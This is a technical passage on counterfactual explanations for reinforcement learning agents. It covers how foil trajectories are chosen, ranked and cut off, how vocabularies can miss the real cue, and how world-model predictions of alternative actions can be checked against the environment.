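The foil policy $\pi_f$ chooses actions from $Q_f$ in the same way that the agent chooses them from $Q_t$. To learn $Q_I$, the method simulates $n$ steps from the present state $s_t$ and rewards only the action the user asked for. In the grid example, that is "right" until the agent reaches the wall and "up" after that. With $\gamma$ for the discount factor as before, the reward in the simulated state $s_i$ is

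$$R_I(s_i,a_f) = \frac{\gamma_f}{\gamma}\; w(s_i,s_t)\,\big[R(s_i,a_f) - R(s_i,a_t)\big](1+\epsilon)$$

$$w(s_i,s_t) = e^{-\left(d(s_i,s_t)/\sigma\right)^2}$$

Here $a_f$ is the user's action, $a_t$ is the agent's, and $d$ is the distance between two states. The bracketed term should supply enough reward to make up for what the agent loses by following the user, and $\epsilon$ adds a margin. The weight $w$ is 1 at the present state and falls with distance, at a rate set by $\sigma$. At a distance of $3\sigma$ it is about 0.0001, so the foil policy has become the agent's own again. The paper therefore recommends simulating at least $3\sigma$ steps. A separate discount factor, $\gamma_f$, sets how far into the future $Q_I$ counts rewards.

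The printed formula needs correcting before it can do this. When the user's action earns less than the agent's, the bracket is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty, so the two rewards should be swapped. Setting $\gamma_f$ to 0 removes the bonus altogether, although the paper describes that setting as forcing the user's action. The bracket also compares immediate rewards, which are both zero at the warehouse dock. It is better to follow the condition the paper states in words, that $Q_f$ for the user's action must exceed $Q_t$ for the agent's.

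On that reading, if the passenger in the lorry example asks about staying behind, the shortfall is 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bonus is 0.22, which raises the value of staying behind to 10.02, just above the 10.0 for moving left. Accelerating needs a bonus of 8.8. Once the car has travelled a distance of $\sigma$, with the shortfall still at 0.2, the weight drops to 0.37 and the bonus to 0.08. Staying behind is then worth only 9.88, so the car moves left. Counting only the immediate bonus, a 10% margin keeps the foil ahead for less than a third of $\sigma$. To keep it ahead for the full distance, $\epsilon$ would have to exceed 1.7.

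The fading is one reason the foil policy may depart from the user's request. Another is that $Q_I$ only adds a preference, which the agent's own values can outweigh. Also, when $\gamma_f$ is close to 1, the policy may skip the requested action now to perform it more often later. Van der Waa and colleagues allow these departures deliberately, arguing that a policy that follows the request "as best as it can" still shows how the agent would behave, whereas forcing every action would not.

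Whether the result still answers the user's question depends on why the foil policy departed from the request. Suppose the policy takes the warehouse robot into the short aisle, where it meets a cart and backs out. That departure answers the question, because it shows the supervisor what is wrong with the aisle. But suppose the robot turns back only because the bonus fades after three steps. It delivers at step 23, six steps later than by the long aisle, without meeting a cart. The supervisor would conclude that the short aisle is slow, even though the robot never tried it. A display could guard against this by marking the first step at which the foil policy departs from the request and giving the cause. If the cause is the fading bonus, the engineer should raise $\sigma$ and run the policy again, or force the whole route and label it as forced.

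### Letting people search for themselves

Users often have follow-up questions that a fixed set of films can't answer. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search a library of recorded clips of a highway-driving agent. They use menus to specify how a clip should start and end and what should hold in between. For example, a user might search for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program turns the query into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, and retrieves the clips that satisfy it. The highway menus allow 30,000 different queries.

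In the first of two studies, 40 people without special training matched queries to clips and descriptions. They were about 90% accurate on four of the six questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

For the second study, the researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students, all with some AI training, had to find what triggered this fault. Eight used the query system, and the other five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks out important moments. After a warm-up task with a different faulty agent, everyone saw two videos of the fault, proposed possible triggers, and then used their system to check them.

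| | Query system (8 people) | Selected clips (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses (0–3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer (0–3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Named the exact trigger in the end | 4 | 1 |
| Revised their first guesses | 6 | 1 |

One person in the query group first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, but eventually worked out the right trigger. In the other group, three people had the right trigger but abandoned it for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't request clips to test their ideas.

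The direction of these results is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence. The groups were tiny, and the clip-watchers started well ahead, which left them less room to improve. The scoring added to the difference, because a first answer earned 2 points if it listed the exact trigger among several guesses, but a final answer had to be a single guess and couldn't earn 2. Anyone who started with 2 points therefore had to end with a higher or lower score. One query user also became more confident in a partly wrong answer by looking for confirmation.

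This kind of search retrieves what the agent has done and doesn't simulate a foil. A search for trips by the lamp-following robot through the short aisle with the lamp lit will find none. The supervisor learns that the robot never goes that way, but not what would happen if it did. A query about the lamp itself could be more revealing, since it would show the route changing with the light, but the supervisor can make that query only if the lamp is on the query menu. A domain expert chooses the menu items in advance and may not think to include the lamp.

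### When the party being checked picks the foil

So far the engineer has wanted the supervisor to understand the robot, but a vendor who wants to sell the robot, or defend it after an accident, has other interests. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) separate cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may contest it. They studied programs that classify people, and explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 such explanations for each person, and "no principled way to choose" among them. The bank can therefore pick the one that is hardest to contest without saying anything false.

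What-if rollouts give a vendor at least as much room to choose a flattering comparison. Suppose the driving agent had wrongly stayed behind the lorry, the action worth 9.8. The vendor can make that choice look prudent by comparing it with the crash. If the examiner insists on a comparison with the better action, the vendor can still choose which random draws to show. With the same scatter as before, the agent's inferior choice comes out ahead in 44% of pairs, so a vendor who runs five pairs has about a 95% chance of getting at least one real simulation that favours it.

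Viewers may not notice that the good option is missing. In the exercise study, Buçinca and colleagues had the AI give wrong advice on some questions. When the foil was a predicted human answer, they made sure it was also wrong on these questions, so the screen compared two bad options. Participants in that group followed the wrong advice 58% of the time, the same rate as those who saw no foil. Across all the groups with AI help, people answered these questions correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI help.

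An examiner can remove much of this freedom by naming the foils, or by fixing the rule for choosing them, the moments to examine and the number of draws before anyone runs a rollout. If an agent has only a few actions, the examiner can require the vendor to show them all. Even when the examiner names the foil, the result depends on settings such as $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$, and a vendor who sets $\sigma$ low can make the foil policy abandon the request almost at once. The examiner therefore needs to see those settings and the actions that the foil policy actually took. Examiners may also overlook some foils, such as accelerating into the gap ahead of the lorry, which an agent trained by someone other than the vendor could propose.

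## Choosing how far ahead and how much detail to show

Whoever chooses the foil must then decide how many steps the imagined trajectories run and how much of each step the viewer sees. Either choice can reverse the viewer's conclusion, even if every simulated step is correct.

### How COViz makes and ranks its films

Amitai and colleagues call their highway method COViz, short for Counterfactual Outcome Visualization. It generates a foil at every state the agent passes through, so users don't have to ask for one.

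1. At each state of a simulated drive, the program forces the agent's second-best action and lets the policy drive on until it has recorded $k$ states. On the highway $k$ was 7, which means one forced action and six of the policy's own.
2. It restores the state, lets the agent take its preferred action, and moves on to the next state.
3. After the drive, it pairs each foil rollout with the $k$ states the agent actually passed through from the same starting point.
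4. It scores all the pairs and shows the viewer the ones with the highest scores.

The researchers ran 200 drives for each agent. At 80 steps a drive, the limit they set in training, that makes 16,000 pairs, and a viewer saw four of them. The scoring rule therefore matters a great deal. COViz takes it from *I Don't Think So*, which used it to compare two agents:

$$\text{Im}(s_i) = \left|V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k})\right|$$

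Here $p$ is the fact, $q$ is the foil and $V$ is the agent's own estimate of its expected return. A pair scores high if the agent values one end state much more than the other, so a danger the agent doesn't recognise adds nothing to the score.

Amitai and colleagues describe the score as the estimated loss from choosing the foil, but it covers only part of that loss. Suppose that the simulator has no randomness and the agent's values are exact. The gap in Q-values then splits in two:

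$$Q(s_i,p) - Q(s_i,q) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j\left(r^p_{i+j} - r^q_{i+j}\right) + \gamma^k\left[V(s^p_{i+k}) - V(s^q_{i+k})\right]$$

The sum covers rewards that arrive during the films, and the bracket covers everything afterwards. COViz scores only the bracket. This matters little on a highway, where the drive has no destination and rewards keep coming, but it can give a very misleading score in the warehouse. Suppose the fact delivers at step 17 and the foil at step 18. If the films last 17 steps, the fact ends with its robot finished, in a state worth 0, while the foil ends with its robot one step from the reward, in a state worth 0.99. The pair scores 0.99, although the foil's total return is less than 0.01 below the fact's. Adding the rewards collected during the films would fix this.

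The score also has no sign, so a pair in which the foil ended better ranks as high as one in which it ended worse. An examiner should want to see both kinds. *Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view. Its method ranks whole trajectories, picks the one with the best outcome among those ranked highest, forces a different action at each of its states, and lets the policy carry on from there. The ranking score multiplies the gap between the best and worst Q-values at each step by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. The method was tested on a simulated lunar lander, using trajectories from throughout its training. The Q-value gap alone picked five trajectories that all ran to the 1,000-step time limit, with an average reward of 117. The combined score picked trajectories averaging 319 steps and a reward of 207, and every alternative to the best of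 them earned less.

When alternatives were selected by Q-value gap alone, some did better than the original, and the paper treats these cases as confusing or incorrect explanations. But for someone checking the agent, an alternative that does better than the agent's choice is the most useful thing a film can show. A procedure that first selects the agent's best run will rarely find one.

### Where to stop

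Amitai and colleagues chose $k$ to suit the highway. If a trajectory has too few steps, the consequence has no time to appear, but as steps are added, the outcome depends more on states that come after the decision. *I Don't Think So* ran its trajectories for 10 steps on the highway and 5 in the video game Frogger, so even closely related methods don't use the same number of steps.

Suppose that a cart stands six steps into the warehouse's short aisle. The films then support a different conclusion at each horizon.

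| Horizon | Long aisle (fact) | Short aisle (foil) | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 12 steps to go | 10 steps to go, aisle looks clear | The robot chose badly |
| 10 steps | 7 steps to go | Waiting behind a cart | The short aisle can jam |
| 40 steps | Delivered at step 17 | Just delivered | The long aisle saved 23 steps |
| 200 steps | Stuck behind a van on a later job | Ahead on a later job | The short aisle was better after all |

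A short horizon can mislead even when nothing is random. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can go down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or up to reach a treasure worth 4 points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards over five steps are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for going up. The totals are close, at 3.52 and 3.26, but a trajectory cut off after four steps would show 2.71 for going down and 0 for going up.

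It is possible to bound what a film leaves out. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, then Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, show that the value beyond horizon $H$ is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a seven-step trajectory could leave out up to 93 of a possible 100 points of discounted reward, and it would take 459 steps to bring that omission below 1 point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 steps would bring it below 1% of the maximum. These figures are for the worst case, in which every later step earns the largest possible reward, so most tasks need far fewer steps.

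Ruggeri and colleagues' example needs about 30 steps to explain the policy's choice. A taxi with limited fuel has to collect a passenger, and each move has a 10% chance of leaving it stuck in traffic, burning fuel. At one state the policy drives south, and the foil is to drive east, after which the taxi refuels first. At step 5, the penalty for running out of fuel favours south, but by step 6 the risks are about equal. South is better because the trip is shorter and needs no refuelling, and the full benefit is visible only by step 29. Someone who stopped at step 5 would wrongly conclude that the policy had picked the route with less risk of running out of fuel.

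For each future step, their display gives the probability of events such as a pickup, a refuelling stop or an empty tank across all possible futures, so viewers aren't misled by a single unrepresentative draw. But it doesn't show which events occur together in the same future, so a viewer can't tell whether the taxis that meet traffic are the same ones that refuel.

Towers and colleagues retrain the agent's network to predict the reward at each future step. They can group neighbouring steps to look further ahead without showing more numbers. Six numbers that each cover five steps reach as far ahead as thirty that each cover one. A final number covers all later steps, so the total still includes their reward. Similarly, an engineer could end each film of a what-if trajectory with the agent's estimate of the return still to come.

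Long horizons have their own problems. Errors in a learned model can build up with every step, and even in a perfect simulator, chance increasingly determines what happens. If a van swerves into the foil car at step 30, the viewer will tend to blame the action at step 1. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in training. Its world models predict what an alternative action would have led to under the same random events as the observed one, and the agent learns from the difference. Keeping the random events the same separates the effect of the action from luck. Films can do this by restoring the simulator's random number generator along with the state. The van then swerves in both films or in neither, unless its driver is reacting to the agent's car.

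### When the two paths rejoin

In the earlier example of the driving agent behind a slow lorry, moving left is worth 10.0 and staying behind is worth 9.8. In the fact, the car moves left at step 1, passes the lorry, and is back in its lane at step 6. In the foil, the program makes the car stay in its lane at step 1. The policy takes over again at step 2 and moves the car left, because it is still behind the lorry, and the car is back in its lane at step 7. Both seven-step films end with the car ahead of the lorry in the same lane, and its two final positions are only a few metres apart. The viewer wanted to know why the agent didn't stay behind the lorry, but both films show it overtaking, and the 0.2 difference in value comes from overtaking one step late.

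Amitai and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried selecting states by the gap in Q-values between the preferred action and another one. The agents had such a strong incentive to return to their original path that the two videos were almost identical. The equation above suggests that if the car can get back, the whole gap is reward lost during the detour, and the more reward each step loses, the sooner a good policy ends the detour. Scoring by the last state gives such pairs a zero, which is a good reason to use it on a highway despite its faults. *I Don't Think So* also discards pairs in which both agents share a state just before the end. Amitai and colleagues note that the problem depends on the domain. A car that has missed its exit, for example, can't simply go back.

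Sometimes the two trajectories soon rejoin, which tells the user that the choice of action hardly mattered. In the submarine game Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compared firing now with doing nothing. The difference in expected reward spiked once in each direction and then vanished, so they infer that an agent that doesn't fire now will fire a moment later. If the user asked whether firing immediately mattered, a display could show the answer "hardly" and stop at the step where the trajectories meet.

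If the user asks about a longer course of action, the foil has to be longer too. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions as future work. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) already lets the user specify one action, several, or a complete route, after which the agent finishes the trajectory itself. One of its explanations covers the forced part plus five more steps. It makes sense to count the horizon from the end of the forced part, because a seven-step clip of a ten-step deviation would end before the agent took over again.

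A fixed sequence of actions can't respond to events, though. If the program holds the car's speed behind the lorry for ten steps and the lorry brakes at the fourth, the car hits it. The crash doesn't show whether staying behind the lorry was a bad choice, because any driver who meant to stay there would have braked too. It is better to force only the lane and let the policy control the speed, or to use a foil policy like the one van der Waa and colleagues build from the user's question.

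Other researchers limit how far the alternative can differ from the original. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) describes earlier work that considers only paths that differ by at most a set number of actions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a series of insulin doses and looks for the closest series that would have controlled blood sugar better. Every alternative this search finds is better than the original, so it can help users find mistakes but can't show them why a good decision was good.

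### From frames to sentences

Raw video shows nearly everything visible, but it doesn't show which part matters, and some consequences are invisible. *Bridging the Gap* uses a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent plans to jump over a skull and fetch a key, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it doesn't attack the skull instead. A video of this foil would show the agent attacking and then reaching the key. It would look like a success because the screen doesn't show that attacking beside a skull costs at least 500.

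A written description can add information that a picture of the trajectory lacks. Van der Waa and colleagues train yes-or-no classifiers that turn each state of their grid world into named concepts, such as being next to a trap or a wall. A second function predicts outcomes, such as reaching the goal or ending up beside the monster, and the designer can mark each outcome as good or bad. The program runs the policy forward, translates every step, and fills in a template that begins "For the next n actions I will mostly perform" and then lists the situations and outcomes ahead. To contrast the fact with the foil, it lists the consequences that only the fact has.

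That subtraction can remove the outcome that explains the choice. In the warehouse, the long aisle leads to a delivery, while the short one leads to a cart and then a delivery. Subtracting the foil's outcomes from the fact's leaves nothing, because the long aisle's advantage is the absence of a cart. The paper also proposes listing the differences in both directions, which would bring back the cart. Neither version would show that one delivery came 23 steps before the other, since a set of outcomes doesn't record order, timing or count.

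Reward components are even more abstract, because they show what kinds of reward the agent expects but not the events that produce them. The warehouse robot has only one kind of reward, so its decomposition would just repeat the Q-values, with one bar for each aisle, at 0.84 and 0.80. The designer's choice of components also matters. Amitai and colleagues' driving agents received rewards for changing lanes, speed and keeping to the right-most lane, and a penalty for collisions. The decomposition had a component for each reward but none for collisions, so the bars couldn't show separately how much the risk of a crash had counted. *TalkToAgent* recovers some of the lost detail by splitting the Q-value by time as well as by kind of reward.

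Alabdulkarim and colleagues turn sources of reward into sentences, such as a warning that one route passes close to dangerous obstacles. For an overview, they average each source's influence over the whole route. If a robot passes a staircase once on a long route, the staircase's average influence would be low, even if that moment is what the user should know about. In their five-step version, they look for the strongest influences near the decision, so they miss a staircase further on.

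### One action or the whole policy

Video summaries of a whole policy leave viewers to work out the pattern from a handful of clips. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) instead has a language model describe the pattern in writing, and experts judged that its summaries captured their own main insights without serious fabrications. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) builds a graph from observations of the agent. Each node is a combination of yes-or-no facts a person chose, and the links record how often the agent took each action there and what happened next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that reliability and readability tend to conflict, and they suggest redesigning the facts when the balance is wrong.

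Such a graph could show the supervisor that the robot nearly always takes the long aisle by day. Like a search of recorded clips, though, it could not show what would happen in the short aisle. A summary can also hide the one odd decision that made the supervisor ask.

Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey on whether people would rather hear about an action or a policy. They showed 82 participants pairs of example explanations for the grid world and asked which one better helped them understand the agent's behaviour. Participants then reported which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations that addressed the agent's strategy rather than a single action, and that gave ample information rather than little.

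This is weak evidence for showing more. The survey measured which explanations people liked, but didn't test whether they could predict what the agent would do next. People don't always prefer the most helpful explanation. In one of Amitai and colleagues' studies, about half the participants gave the lowest ranking to the display that produced the most correct answers. Van der Waa and colleagues add that the grid was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. A supervisor who has just watched a robot make a strange turn might well prefer an explanation of that turn.

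### When the vocabulary omits the real cue

An explanation can mention only the concepts its designer listed. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agents scored well, and heat maps of the important pixels looked sensible. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents couldn't catch the ball. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so its paddle indicates roughly where the ball is, and the agents had learned to rely on that paddle. A designer who listed only the ball, the agent's own paddle and the distance between them would get a fluent explanation of every move, but none would mention the opponent.

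Delfosse and colleagues' remedy is an agent that bases its actions on a list of named concepts. If an expert deletes the opponent's position from the list, the agent has to learn to use the ball. Van der Waa and colleagues' agent learns from the original states, and the concepts only translate those states for the user. If a concept is deleted from their list, the agent keeps using the information it described, but the explanation can no longer show this.

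The lamp-following robot would go undetected in the same way if the list contained carts, crates and aisles but no lamp. *Bridging the Gap* includes a check for incomplete lists. To explain why an action failed, its program collects the concepts that were absent at the time, then samples states in which the action works and removes any concept that is also absent there. If none remains, the program reports that the list is incomplete. In the warehouse, "aisle clear" would remain, so the program would report no gap. The check identifies what a robot needs to get through the aisle, but the missing concept concerns what makes this robot turn.

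A more direct check is to search the robot's log for moments when the robot acted differently even though the list describes them identically. The log from one morning with carts in the aisle and a dead bulb over the entrance would be enough for this check.

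## Checking predicted consequences against the environment

An imagined trajectory can show events that would never happen, even with a well-chosen foil, a sensible horizon and a complete list of concepts. Engineers can read the rules of a simulator they wrote by hand, but they have to check a learned world model by comparing its predictions with what happens in the environment. This comparison is more important for the foil than for the fact.

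### Why the foil is the weaker film

A world model learns from recorded experience, most of which usually comes from the agent's own policy. The lamp-following robot has driven down the long aisle by day thousands of times, but it may never have entered the short aisle with the lamp lit. The model therefore has plenty of data to support its predicted video of the fact (what the robot does) and almost none to support its video of the foil (the alternative), though both look equally sharp.

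Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, give a short proof of how little such data can teach. Suppose that the records contain only one action for each situation $x$, namely $a = \pi(x)$, and that a model $f(x,a)$ predicts whether the task succeeds. One can then define a second model that ignores the action it receives:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

Both models make the same prediction for every recorded example, so they have the same training error and we can't use the records to choose between them. In the warehouse, a model that predicts a quick delivery whenever the lamp is lit, whichever aisle the robot enters, would fit the lamp-follower's daytime records perfectly.

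The proof shows that the records allow such a model, but training may not produce it. A network can also generalise from related situations. But the lamp-follower has used the short aisle only at night, when nobody was picking orders, so a model that generalised from those trips would predict an unobstructed trip by day too.

*pico-WAM* (2026) studies this gap in a small world action model that proposes actions, predicts their consequences and scores them. Its demonstrations contain only the actions that experts chose, but its planner has to score others. Adding simulator runs that branched off into other actions improved the model's ranking of its options. In a separate test, scoring the model's proposals with the simulator's true costs substantially raised the robot's task coverage, because the model had been proposing good actions that its scores failed to pick out.

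### MuZero's model on unfamiliar actions

MuZero, which searches a tree of predicted hidden states before it moves, shows how much this matters for a planner. For *What model does MuZero learn?*, Jinke He and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a lunar module, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so bad luck couldn't account for a wrong prediction. From a given state, the researchers took a sequence of $h$ actions and compared the rewards it really earned, $r$, with the rewards the model predicted, $\hat r$:

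$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

The first test used the policy that had collected the training data, where the model should do best. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, 10 steps in the control tasks and 5 in Breakout, even though training had covered horizons of that length.

Next they ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four actions in the other two, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agent settled on fewer actions.

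A third experiment used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In the two control tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the agent learned later. The agent's own model is therefore likely to predict poorly when an examiner uses it to check whether the agent overlooked a better course of action.

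MuZero performs well anyway. The paper suggests this is because its search favours actions that its policy network already rates as likely, which are the ones its model predicts well. When the researchers removed this preference and replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, the search failed completely in the lunar lander and Breakout. In the pole task it worked somewhat, but far worse than the same search with the true simulator. A what-if rollout lacks this protection because its purpose is to show an action that the agent did not favour.

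### How errors add up

Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so small errors matter more as the horizon grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 2% chance of getting each step wrong, independently of the other steps. The chance that it gets all $n$ steps of a rollout right is then $0.98^n$. That is about 87% for 7 steps, the length of the highway films in COViz, 45% for the 40-step film of the short aisle, and 36% for 50 steps. For the 40-step film to be right 90% of the time, the model could get only about one step in 380 wrong.

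A comparison also requires both predicted trajectories to be right. If sparse data doubles the foil's error rate from 2% to 4% per step, a 7-step foil is right about 75% of the time, and both trajectories are right only about 65% of the time.

Some real errors are harmless, such as the wrong shade of floor. Others put the model in a situation unlike anything in its records, where further errors become more likely. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two defences developed for training and planning. A method called MBPO keeps imagined rollouts short, and one called PETS trains several models, known as an ensemble, so that planning can take uncertainty into account.

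The first defence isn't always possible in an explanation, because the imagined trajectory has to run until the cart appears. The second helps only where the models disagree. Five models trained on the same night-time trips may all predict that the short aisle is clear by day, and their agreement would make the prediction look reliable.

### "Usually" and "this time"

Whether an imagined trajectory is correct also depends on whether it is meant to show what usually happens when the agent takes the short aisle or what would have happened if it had taken that aisle this morning. *CG-World* (2026), a dataset and protocol for world models, defines a separate kind of rollout for each.

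A structural causal model makes the difference exact. Kim and colleagues write the environment as a deterministic function,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

in which $u_t$ stands for everything that the state and action leave to chance, such as a gust of wind or a cart round the corner. To find out what usually follows from the foil, one draws fresh values of $u_t$ many times. To find out what would have followed this time, one needs the value that actually occurred, and the calculation has three steps.

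1. Abduction: use the observed outcome to work out which values of $u_t$ could have produced it, and how probable each one is.
2. Intervention: replace the agent's action with the foil and leave everything else alone.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from $f$ with the foil and the inferred values of $u_t$.

*Counterfactual World Models* illustrates the problem with a boat in a hidden current. Suppose the boat travels 10 m in whatever direction it heads, plus any drift, and the current is as likely to push it north as south. The boat heads east and ends up 10 m east and 3 m south. Abduction gives a southward drift of 3 m, intervention turns the boat north, and prediction subtracts the drift from the 10 m of travel, so the boat would have ended up 7 m north. Averaged over currents, a boat that heads north ends up 10 m north. That average is correct, but a film that showed it as the outcome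 of this trip would overstate the distance by 3 m.

Sometimes the observed outcome doesn't help determine what would have happened under another action. When the warehouse robot takes the long aisle, its trip is the same whether or not a cart is standing in the short one. Abduction therefore leaves the chance of a cart at three in ten. Unless a ceiling camera or the order-picking log recorded the short aisle, the best available answer about what would have happened there this morning is the same as for mornings in general.

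### Why records alone can't answer "this time"

The impossibility proof in *Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) relies on a gap in a boat's trip records. The boat makes each trip under one heading, so no record covers two headings in the same current.

A current that pushes an eastbound boat 3 m south might push a northbound boat 3 m south in one possible world and 3 m north in another. For the eastbound trip above, this means the northbound boat would have covered 7 m in the first world and 13 m in the second. If northward and southward drifts are equally common, both worlds produce identical records for every heading, so collecting more trips or using a larger network won't show which world is real. The second world is physically strange, but ruling it out requires knowledge about currents that the records don't contain.

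The same ambiguity affects models that generate futures from random noise. Ordinary training determines only the range of outcomes for each action, not which noise value under one action matches which value under another. When Kim and colleagues have no better data, they recover the noise that reproduces the observed outcome and reuse it with the foil. They note that any matching consistent with the environment will do for their purpose, since they use the alternatives to train a policy and need estimates that are right on average. But a supervisor who asks about one particular morning needs the true matching. Their other method avoids the problem by training on pairs of outcomes that share the same chance events, but it requires a way to produce such pairs, usually a simulator.

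Written as a formula, the repair proposed in *Counterfactual World Models* is

$$\hat s_{t+1}(a') = s_{t+1} + \mu(s_t, a') - \mu(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the world model's average prediction, $a_t$ the action taken and $a'$ the foil. With positions in metres east and north, the boat example gives $(10,-3) + (0,10) - (10,0) = (0,7)$, the same answer as the three steps. *WhatIf* (2026), published the same month, reaches the same impossibility result and applies the same kind of repair to robots that handle objects, so that the predicted outcome of each alternative action reflects the friction and contacts that actually occurred.

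In one set of tests, the repaired model searched each past event for an action that would have reached the goal. It found one in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome. But the repair depends on several assumptions, and the table gives cases, mostly from the paper, in which each holds or fails.

| Assumption | A case where it holds | A case where it fails |
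|---|---|---|
| Past actions depended only on what the model also sees, plus independent randomness | An autopilot steers by the model's own camera | A skipper feels the current and steers against it |
| The records cover the foil | The boat has tried every rudder position | The autopilot has never turned hard |
| The disturbance adds a force of its own | A current pushes a boat | A worn motor delivers only part of each command |
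| No contact or jam occurs during the step | An arm moves through free air | A pusher may or may not touch a block |
| The step is short | Control at tens of steps a second | One prediction spans a long trip |
| The model's input determines how the system responds | Past frames reveal the boat's speed | A single frame shows a fast-moving object |
| The predicted quantities respond smoothly to the disturbance | Positions | Raw pixels |

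The repair can give a wrong prediction when a motor is worn. Suppose full power should move a boat 10 m and half power 5 m, but the worn motor delivers only 70% of each command. At full power the boat covers 7 m, which is 3 m short. For half power, the repair predicts $7 + 5 - 10 = 2$ m, but the boat would have covered 3.5 m. The repair applies the same 3 m shortfall at half power, where the actual shortfall would be only 1.5 m.

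The repair works less well for a cart in the aisle, which is either there or not. The short trip takes 15 steps when the aisle is clear and 40 when it is blocked, for an average of 22.5. If the long trip took the expected 17 steps, the repair predicts that the short one would have taken 22.5, which no trip takes. In the paper's experiments with a pusher and a block, the repair predicted the block's speed less accurately than ignoring the observed outcome did.

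We can detect some of these failures from records of past trips. For instance, if outcomes vary much more under one action than another, the disturbance probably scales with the command. But we can't confirm from records that the repair is safe without knowledge of the mechanism, a simulator, or repeated trials under the same disturbance.

### Does the prediction follow the action?

Both questions assume that the model's prediction depends on the action it receives. In several tests from 2026, this dependence was often weak.

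The most direct test is to execute the action and compare the result with the prediction. For *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,750 action sequences from 50 simulated robot tasks. These consisted of expert demonstrations, expert actions moved to a different starting state, slightly altered expert actions, actions from learned policies, and samples from the whole range of feasible movements. They replayed every sequence in the simulator from the same start as the prediction, then compared the path of the robot's grippers with the one in the generated video.

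All six models trained on expert demonstrations did worse on the other kinds of sequence. Their error rose by 0.022–0.048 m on a measure that adds a fixed penalty for broken-looking videos. Without the penalty, it rose by 0.010–0.035 m, and the share of broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. An error of a few centimetres can make a gripper miss a cup. Training on a wider range of actions helped, cutting the overall error of a model called Motus from 0.071 to 0.037 m.

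A convincing video of a success that would never have happened can be harder to notice than a broken video. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, and Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, use the term "optimism bias" for a model's tendency to predict success even when the action should fail. They altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or opening the gripper too early. AI judges, which they had compared with human annotators, then assessed the videos. Across 12 model configurations, the share of videos that showed the failure ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%. A model can score high, and so appear unbiased, because its videos are too poor to show a recognisable success.

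Further training on successful demonstrations raised the rate at which one model, DreamDojo-2B, completed tasks under normal actions from 14% to 92%. The same training cut its preservation of failures from 48.7% to 23.1%, so the foil became less accurate even as the fact became more accurate. If the warehouse robot had such a model, the film of the short aisle would show a smooth delivery, and the supervisor would conclude that the robot had chosen badly.

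Xu and colleagues measured the same bias against known outcomes, which they obtained by altering successful demonstrations from a chosen moment onwards and running the results in a simulator. A released robot model predicted success for 79% of the 484 altered sequences that failed. The probability that it scored a randomly chosen success, from the 1,196 altered sequences that still succeeded, above a randomly chosen failure was 0.497, which is no better than chance.

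Retraining on altered sequences with verified outcomes brought the 79% down to 30% and raised the 0.497 to 0.743. Three further training runs gave worse results, and the average over all four was 38%. The retrained model also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of the successes, compared with 31% for a model given the same amount of ordinary training. On a different set of tasks, the retrained model would have looked best if only false successes were counted, because it predicted success for under 3% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes.

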